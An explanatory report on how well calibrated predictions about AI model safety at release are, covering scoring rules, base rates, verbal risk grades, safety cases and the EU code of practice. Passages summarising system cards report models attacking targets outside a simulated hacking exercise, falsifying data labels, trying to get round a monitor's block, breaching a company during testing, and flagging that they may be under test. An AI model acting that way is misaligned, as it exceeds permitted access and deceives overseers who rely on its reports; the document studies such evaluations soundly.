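# How well calibrated are expert predictions about the safety of AI systems at release?

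## What does it mean for a safety prediction to be well calibrated?

Before a company releases an AI model, people inside and outside the company predict how it will behave once the public can use it, including whether it will stay within its instructions, whether it has dangerous abilities, and whether anyone will be harmed. A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the predicted events happen. For example, events she calls 90% likely should happen about 90% of the time. The methods for checking calibration come mostly from weather forecasting, where each day's rain forecast can be checked the next day. Predictions about AI releases take longer to check, and many don't include a number.

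### The predictions inside one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and gave its reasons in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and its own judgement of the risk. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as Critical for cybersecurity capability. "Critical" is a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards.

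The card also reports many test results. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model would try to get round a block after a second model had stopped one of its actions as unsafe. Astra never tried, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. OpenAI also simulated Astra's use by its own employees by having it write a new final turn for each of 54,218 past coding tasks. An automated monitor then flagged turns that showed serious misbehaviour, meaning things a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI's stated aim was to forecast how the rate of misbehaviour would change with the new model. It warned that the result was more informative about use inside the company than outside it.

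Two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, were less comfortable. AISI put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence either way, because Astra's outputs so often included statements that it might be in a test.

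OpenAI concluded that its alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". In that sentence, OpenAI doesn't give a number for its confidence or name the event that would prove it wrong. Most of the surrounding figures are measurements, which become predictions when someone uses them to judge what Astra will do next.

### Four things a safety prediction can be about

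A safety outcome is whatever somebody can later check the prediction against. Test results are the easiest to check, because somebody can run the test, but the prediction still has to specify the set-up. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, Sol produced unwanted outcomes 18.8% of the time on its own and 8.0% of the time when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The forecast "Sol will cause unwanted outcomes in fewer than 10% of tasks" is therefore true only when Sol has the policy. Published results can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

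Whether a model crosses a risk threshold is a less clear-cut question, because the developer sets the threshold and generally announces whether the model has crossed it. Anyone who forecasts a crossing is therefore partly forecasting the developer's judgement. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, so forecasters need to specify which version they mean.

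For a rate of misbehaviour after release, somebody has to count. OpenAI did so for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. As OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes, the company registered in advance how often it expected 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and then measured them in real traffic. This takes access to private conversations, which outsiders mostly lack, and a grader whose definition of misbehaviour stays the same before and after. (OpenAI uses the phrase "rate calibration" for closeness between the estimated and the observed rate. That is a different property. An estimate of 15 cases per 100,000 may land near an observed 10 without anybody having stated a probability. To test calibration in the ordinary sense, OpenAI would have to say something like "80% likely that the rate falls between 5 and 20 per 100,000", for many behaviours,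 and see how many of the ranges held.)

The remaining kind is a harmful event, such as a break-in or an injury. The forecaster needs a definition of "serious", a time window, and a rule for deciding whether the model caused the harm. She also depends on somebody noticing the harm, because if nobody discovers an incident, the release is recorded as safe.

### How to score a set of forecasts

Under the standard definition in statistics, predictions are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) illustrates this with a forecast of 0.80. Among all cases given a probability of about 0.80, the event should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, because a useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities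 to things that happen than to things that don't.

The most common score rewards both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to mark weather forecasters that would not tempt them to write down something other than what they believed. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *y*, over *N* forecasts:

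$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran up to 2, and scores on his scale need halving.)

A forecaster gets the best expected result under this score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *p* but writes down *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen her expected score. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that a plain tally of right and wrong calls is not strictly proper, because it counts only which side of 50% the forecast falls on. It gives "51% safe" and "99% safe" the same mark.

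The log score is also strictly proper. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score for that forecast is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite. Safety claims are often close to certain, so the choice between the two scores can determine which forecaster is rated better.

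### Twenty releases

Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 model releases and each time gives a 90% probability to "no serious incident within 90 days". Fifteen releases pass without an incident and five do not, so she was overconfident, because she said 90% and the statement was true 75% of the time. Each release without an incident adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total and each release with one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her Brier score, where lower is better, is (15 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.21. If she had said 75% every time, she would have scored 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is (0.90 − 0.75)², the squared gap between her forecast and the actual rate.

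That gap is one part of a general split, which Murphy published in 1973 and which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out in full. Group the forecasts by stated probability. In group *k* there are *n* forecasts with the stated probability *p*, and the event happened in a fraction *o* of them. Write *ō* for the fraction over all the forecasts together. Then:

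$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term measures error, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The discrimination term is subtracted from the score, so a larger value is better. Many papers call these terms "reliability" and "resolution". The uncertainty term depends only on the events, so in the example it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for every forecaster.

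Here are four ways of forecasting the same 20 releases:

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.21 |
| 75% for all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 90% for ten releases (nine pass), 60% for the other ten (six pass) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| 60% for the 15 that pass, 40% for the five that fail | 0.16 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.16 |

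The constant 75% forecast is perfectly calibrated but almost useless to a developer deciding which releases to hold back, because it gives the five that went wrong the same number as the fifteen that did not. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that a constant forecast at the overall frequency is the only kind that is calibrated and has no discrimination. The forecaster who split the releases into 90% and 60% put four of the five incidents in her 60% group, so delaying those ten releases would have postponed most of the incidents.

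The forecasts in the last row have the best score in the table even though they are badly calibrated, since everything rated 60% passed and everything rated 40% failed. The forecaster can tell safe releases from unsafe ones perfectly, but her probabilities are too close to 50%. Anyone who has seen her record can correct this by moving her forecasts closer to 0% and 100%. A constant forecast of 75% can't be corrected this way because it doesn't distinguish safe releases from unsafe ones.

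The log score can be split in a similar way, and *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the formulas. The evaluator who always said 90% scores 0.655, of which 0.092 is her calibration error. The constant prediction of 75% scores 0.562.

Overconfidence in one kind of case can make an otherwise accurate forecaster score worse than someone who gives the same forecast every time. Siegert constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. She states the exact probability for the first five but says 100% for the sixth, where the true probability is 55%. Her calibration term, which is a penalty, is 0.034, and her discrimination term, which is a credit, is only 0.029. She therefore scores worse than someone who says 30% every time and knows nothing about any particular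 case.

### Where the 75% would come from

The constant forecast of 75% has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that figure beforehand. It is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in similar cases, before considering the details of the present one. The past cases a forecaster uses to estimate it are called the reference class. Brier saw the same problem with rain forecasts, and assumed that forecasters would use climate records. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his scale, and a constant 20% taken from the records would have scored 0.44, so an imperfect base rate made the score only slightly worse.

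Forecasters of AI releases have no such records, and they have to choose the reference class themselves. For Astra, it might be all major releases by any company, only OpenAI's major releases, or models at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The last class sounds the most relevant, but it contained no earlier OpenAI models because Astra was the company's first at that level. Forecasters therefore have to take a base rate from a broader class and then argue about how far to adjust it for Astra. People often skip the base rate and go straight to the details of the case, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

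The uncertainty term also makes it risky to compare scores across different sets of questions. If 99% of releases pass without incident, a forecaster who always gives a 99% chance of no incident gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without distinguishing one release from another. A score of 0.165 looks much worse, even though it took skill to achieve.

### What one incident can show

A single outcome cannot show that a forecast was miscalibrated unless the forecast was 100%. Suppose that an evaluator gives a 90% chance of "no serious incident" and an incident follows. Calibrated 90% forecasts fail one time in ten, and over 20 independent forecasts of that kind, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. The incident should still shift opinion a little, because it was four times as likely if the true chance of no incident was 60% as it was if the chance was 90%.

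Five failures in 20 releases are decent evidence of overconfidence, but not proof, because five or more would still occur about 4% of the time if the true chance of a pass were 90% for each release. Chance also raises the calibration term, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who predicts 90% in 20 cases should expect a term of about 0.0045 rather than zero.

With more data, forecasters can draw a reliability diagram, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities stated for them. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. The forecasts must first be sorted into groups, and the choice of groups can greatly change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues took 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and found that 9, 10 and 11 equal groups gave drastically different pictures. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups by assuming that events never become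 less frequent as their stated probability rises. They caution that their error bands treat the cases as independent, or at least interchangeable. Successive AI models from one company share training methods, safeguards and staff, so five incidents might have a single cause and carry much less information than five independent ones would.

### Predictions that nobody can score

Measuring calibration requires a stated probability and an outcome that people can agree on. The claim in Anthropic's report that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" does not appear to supply either. A scorable replacement might be "There is a 90% chance that no outside organisation will report, within 90 days of release, a break-in by this model that the developer then confirms." This version is narrower and clumsier, and it leaves out most of what people mean by harm, so a developer could have an excellent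 record on scorable questions and still be wrong about the ones that matter.

Some claims are hard to score even when they are specific. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that its existing production safeguards "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident", in which its models had breached that company during testing. One can rerun the attack with the safeguards on, as OpenAI did in some form, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had been on during the original test.

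A forecast can also become impossible to score because people act on it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up with development. A forecast that releasing one of these models now would lead to a serious incident then cannot be checked. If developers hold back the models that look dangerous, the most pessimistic forecasts are the least likely to be scored.

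### Who makes the predictions

Developers' staff have the most information, including the training history and the internal monitoring data, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside evaluators are more independent but have less access. Apollo had three days with Astra, and high-throughput access to its visible reasoning on only two of them. Superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have a record of scored predictions but don't necessarily know anything about the model. Surveyed experts know the field, though many may never have had a forecast scored.

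Language models now assess AI safety too. Anthropic's risk report included a review by its model Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude is an awkward choice of reviewer because Anthropic made it. But a language model can quickly answer thousands of forecasting questions, so its calibration is easy to measure, at least on questions whose outcomes are soon known.

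## How do developers and evaluators state their confidence that a model is safe to release?

Developers usually use words rather than numbers to state how confident they are that a model is safe to release. They grade the risk ("very low"), declare that the model has not reached a risk threshold, or say that they cannot rule out a danger. These are quite different claims, and outsiders can later check very few of them against what happened.

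### Grades of risk

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 graded the misalignment risk from the company's models "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 graded the risk "low".

Anthropic changed the grade from "very low" to "low" in its Risk Report of 14 August, three weeks after the Opus 5 card, so in September it could write that the risk "remains" low. It did not claim that Opus 5.5 was the more dangerous model. The Risk Report is broader than the cards and, as Anthropic explained in February, comes out every three to six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company had disclosed several incidents. A news report on Webull, a trading platform,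 mentions that Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic also acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The new grade could therefore mean that the risk had risen, that Anthropic had become less sure of its estimate, or both. A numerical estimate with a range would have shown which. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the company had put the chance of such a harm within a year at 0.1% in July, probably between 0.05% and 0.2%, and at 0.3% in September, probably between 0.05% and 2%. Readers would have seen that the estimate had tripled and that the company had become much less certain.

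The two cards also describe slightly different events. In July the grade covered "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and in September it covered "catastrophic harm". Anthropic had defined misaligned actions in an April risk document as those that go against Claude's constitution (the company's written account of how Claude should behave) or are otherwise self-evidently undesirable, whether or not the model intends the harm. Honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people don't count.

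For about a year before August, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low". In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and it used almost the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 still rated the risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", because the company's scale was too coarse to show the increase.

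Releases graded "very low" risk should lead to fewer harmful events than releases graded "low". Given enough releases, somebody could check this order, which would test the grades' discrimination. Their calibration still couldn't be tested, because nobody has said how often harm should follow a "low" grade.

The facts behind a grade are sometimes easier to check than the grade. Anthropic's August report also raised the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the company had discovered that a safeguard it believed was on had been off for eleven months. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, some of the traffic from outside contractors who rate Claude's answers bypassed the filters for dangerous biology, involving about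 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the exchanges again, found 1,197 conversations that might be worrying, and concluded after manual review that none had clearly given anyone significant help towards a weapon.

### Thresholds, and what a developer "cannot rule out"

A statement that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold seems easier to score because it is a yes-or-no claim. Anthropic made three such statements in the Opus 5 card, and they differ more than they appear to.

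The first concerns CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it "conservatively" treats Opus 5 as if it does. This is a decision about safeguards and not a forecast that the model would help such people, so a later study finding that it gave them little help would not show that Anthropic had made a bad forecast.

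Anthropic determined that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Automated tests didn't settle the matter, since Opus 5 performed about as well on them as the stronger Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic gave weight to a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 dropped part of the goal in one attempt and delivered 17 unranked designs. In its other attempt, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Three runs are weak evidence for a yes-or-no determination, and a probability would have let Anthropic show how weak it considered that evidence.

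A model crosses Anthropic's third threshold, for the automation of AI research, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its staff, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. It publishes those measures only in part, for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't check the second finding. The company used to run a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, because a model that failed them probably lacked the dangerous ability. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, so the results are now weak evidence for or against that ability.

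The card does include numerical statements of uncertainty. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic also reported that monitoring had caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. Neither figure is a probability of harm. OpenAI's advance forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave are closer to one, because the company could count the misbehavior after release.

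The least committal wording developers use is "cannot rule out." On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it. Strictly, the August statement claimed only that the probability was above zero. It would have been just as true if Astra had fallen well short, so the outcome doesn't show that it was a good forecast. If OpenAI had given a probability, the forecast could have been scored. A forecast of 70% would have received a Brier score of 0.09, and 20% would have received 0.64, where lower is better.

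The phrase had a practical use. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. A developer that has promised to act unless it can exclude a danger needs a way to announce that it can't. Readers go wrong when they treat that announcement as an estimate of the risk.

### What outside evaluators put their names to

An evaluator who reviews a developer's report has at least two questions to answer: whether its conclusion is correct, and whether the report adequately supports it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has given different answers to them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this, a view METR could hold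 while also thinking that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not, though with less confidence than in earlier reports. The two views may be far apart or nearly the same, since someone who saw a 30% chance of a crossing could call it plausible and still think it probably hadn't happened. If both sides had given probabilities, readers could see how much they disagreed.

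The conditions of a review also affect how much weight a reviewer's agreement deserves. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research, including extensive non-public data.

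Critics have trouble getting a developer to change a risk rating expressed in words, such as "low". The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic may have thought the objections too small to matter. But "low" covers a wide range of risk, so a company can concede many objections and keep the same rating. If it had written "0.3%", it would have to raise the figure or explain why it hadn't.

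### What readers take the words to mean

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI developers did. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that in 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

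Agencies have published scales that assign probabilities to words, but the scales differ. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% under the US intelligence standard, ICD 203, and 0% to 10% under the guidance of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A danger with a 15% probability is therefore "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but "unlikely" under the IPCC guidance.

Readers also do not reliably follow a scale they have been given. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to assign numerical probabilities to sentences from climate reports. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" interpreted as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. The answers came closer to the IPCC's guidance when the numerical range appeared beside the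 term in the sentence.

*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested how much it matters where the numerical ranges appear. In the study, 924 people read statements that used the intelligence terms. Without any guidance, 32% of interpretations on average agreed with the official meaning. Agreement rose to 66% when the range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the ranges in a table one click away, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help substantially. A developer that defines its terms on page 22 of a long report should therefore probably not expect readers of the summary to apply the definitions.

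These experiments tested words for probability, and "low risk" is even vaguer because risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. A 2% chance of a minor data leak and a 0.01% chance of a pandemic might both be called low risks. Developers have a reasonable motive for preferring words, because a figure such as 0.3% suggests a precision that nobody has. They could address that concern by giving a wide range such as 0.05% to 2%, which still excludes 10%, whereas "low" may not.

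### How a safety case carries confidence upwards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one about cyber misuse. Its top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support this, that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of novel ones. Further claims support those, and the lowest-level claims rest on test results and expert judgements.

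The researchers used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which confidence means how strongly one believes that the argument adequately supports its top claim. They compare it to the 95% confidence of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have come true 19 times in 20, a figure that describes her forecasting method rather than tomorrow's weather.

Confidence in a safety argument and the probability that the system is safe are different quantities, but they are easily confused. Suppose an evaluator has 70% confidence in a safety case and believes the system still has an even chance of being safe if the argument fails. Her probability of safety is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. A developer can also raise its confidence in an argument by weakening the claim. For example, it is hard to support the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but easier to support the claim that the probability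 of damage above some stated amount is at most 1%.

When a top claim needs every part of the argument to hold, small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues combined them in two ways. One multiplies the confidences in the parts together, which assumes that the parts fail independently. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a floor on the overall confidence however the failures are related. For a fragment of the cyber case with only seven parts, they found that 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each. The arithmetic for lower levels is discouraging:

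| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

A full safety case has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% confidence would be very hard to reach for any part that depends on a judgement about the future, and they leave open whether a realistic method could provide the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. One remedy they point to is supporting the same claim with several different lines of argument, so that the claim is still supported if one fails.

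In its August Risk Report, Anthropic claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence and rates the likelihood of such misalignment based on each. The rating is "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current models' alignment, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and on the training the current models actually received.

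Four modest reasons may or may not add up to "very unlikely", depending on how independent they are. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds, and each reason alone would divide the odds of misalignment by three. Four independent reasons would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If the reasons share a weakness, such as the model behaving well whenever it suspects a test, they might count as only two independent reasons, and the probability would be 10%. Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means a 60% chance, and a misaligned model would always try to cause such harm, the remaining risk is about 0.5% in the first case and 4% in the second. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both.

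Someone still has to estimate the probabilities that the argument depends on. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see each other's reasons and then revise. Their version replaces all the experts with language models. Another evaluator can rerun this panel and read its reasoning, which is hard to do with a committee of people. The team tested the procedure and then used it to estimate the probability of particular "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the cyber argument if they proved correct.

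A reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate. A panel of models that share training data may agree on the same wrong estimate, such as 97%, every time, and revising their answers after seeing each other's won't help if they all make the same mistake. Language models' accuracy as forecasters can be tested on questions with known outcomes, but the results may not carry over to doubts about a safety case. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought the attempt was worthwhile partly because it improved the argument. They recommend that people outside the company also look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

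Safety standards for cars and aircraft software set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards, so each developer decides for itself how much assurance is enough.

### What the EU code asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a common requirement. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists the code among the rules that its compliance framework addresses.

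The code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer may give a probability distribution or a range of percentages paired with a range of damages. It may also describe the probability as "unlikely" and the severity as "high", or assign a single grade such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet the requirement without stating anything that others could later use to assess its calibration.

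Its forecasting requirement is more demanding. Developers define tiers of risk, at least some of them based on what a model can do. For each systemic risk, they must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other companies. Developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

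A date range can be scored as a forecast if it includes a probability, for example "80% likely between March and December 2027". The developer will know the outcome within a few years, much sooner than anyone will know the true frequency of AI catastrophes. But the company influences the outcome by choosing what to train and when, and, as with risk thresholds, it judges the result itself. Even so, if companies published a series of these forecasts, they would build a track record on a question that matters for safety.

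The code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide, after estimating a risk, whether it is acceptable. In setting the margin, they should consider how far their tests may have understated the model's abilities and how accurate similar assessments have been.

### A probability is not a precaution

An invented example shows why the placement matters. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 unit and that a harmful failure costs 100. If the probability of failure is *p*, the expected value of releasing it is

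$$1 - 100p$$

so release pays only if *p* is below 1%. A developer who puts the risk at 0.5% expects to gain half a unit and releases the model. If models that the developer rates at 0.5% actually fail 2% of the time, the expected result is a loss of one unit, and the decision should have gone the other way. In everyday terms 0.5% and 2% are both small, and a developer might well describe either as "low".

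A risk estimate should also account for the evaluator's uncertainty about the risk. For example, an evaluator might be 75% sure that the probability of failure is 0.1%, but think there is a 25% chance that she has misunderstood the model and the probability is 5%. Her overall probability of failure is then 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 1.3%, without any margin added for caution. Reporting only her most likely value, 0.1%, would leave out most of this risk and support a release that the overall probability doesn't support.

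The argument for keeping caution separate from the probability estimate is that other people need to use the estimate. A calibrated probability can inform the release decision, the budget for safeguards and the price of insurance, which each call for a different amount of caution. It also makes it possible to score evaluators. If an evaluator always quadruples her estimates to be safe, events that she calls 2% likely will happen 0.5% of the time, and nobody can tell from her record whether she misjudged the models or padded the figures. Several people can also add margins without noticing the total. Suppose the true risk is 0.3%. A tester doubles it to 0.6%, her manager doubles it again to 1.2%, and the company turns down a release that was worth 0.7 units on average. All three acted reasonably, but the final estimate included a fourfold margin that nobody chose.

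Those who prefer to add a safety margin to the risk estimate argue that an executive who receives an honest 0.5% may be facing a launch date and a competitor, and may not apply any caution. Tests also tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because an evaluator is more likely to miss an ability the model has than to observe one it lacks. And since a failure does 100 times as much harm as a release does good, overestimating the risk seems less harmful than underestimating it.

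The point about tests is a good reason to correct the estimate, but not to pad it. If events given a 0.5% probability have happened 2% of the time, the calibrated estimate is 2%. The formula already uses the unequal consequences to set the 1% threshold, so adjusting the probability for them too would count them twice. The remaining reason for padding is distrust of the person making the decision, which may well be justified. An evaluator with this worry can report her estimate and her recommended limit separately, for example "0.5%, and I would not release above 0.2%", so that an executive who overrides her has to do so openly.

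In one part of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported its evidence of danger separately from its decision about how cautious to be. It said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way of getting the model past its safeguards with very serious consequences. It still set its cyber filters to a "temporarily wider safety margin", which meant blocking more harmless requests. Readers can disagree with that decision without having to guess whether Anthropic overstated the danger.

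## Why do experts give probabilities that are too confident or ignore base rates?

A decision to release an AI system can depend on whether someone estimates a risk at 0.5% or 2%. Psychologists have studied how people estimate probabilities since the 1960s, mostly by testing students, but sometimes army officers, doctors and political analysts. They report that people commonly give too little weight to base rates and state probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their knowledge justifies. Critics have shown that the size of both errors depends on how the researcher asks the question, so applying these findings to AI requires some care.

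### Engineers, lawyers and army officers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

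It is hard to say how much a liking for carpentry should count in favour of "engineer", but the experiment doesn't depend on it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be written in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{engineer}\mid\text{description})}{P(\text{lawyer}\mid\text{description})}=\frac{P(\text{engineer})}{P(\text{lawyer})}\times\frac{P(\text{description}\mid\text{engineer})}{P(\text{description}\mid\text{lawyer})}$$

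The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the description points to an engineer. It is the same for both groups, so their odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, whatever the description. If the group with 30 engineers gives Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, the group with 70 should give him about 84%. Over the five descriptions, the two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

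The participants had understood the proportions, since they typically gave the correct answers, 30% in one group and 70% in the other, when they knew nothing about the man. Kahneman and Tversky also made up a description of a man called Dick that was meant to give no clue to his job. It said he was 30, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so people ignored the base rate when they were given even a useless description.

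Kahneman and Tversky argued that people ignore base rates because they judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of the typical case. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable young man with a taste for science fiction. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The students also distrusted the type of personality test that the sketch supposedly came from, and expected predictions based on it to be right 23% of the time.

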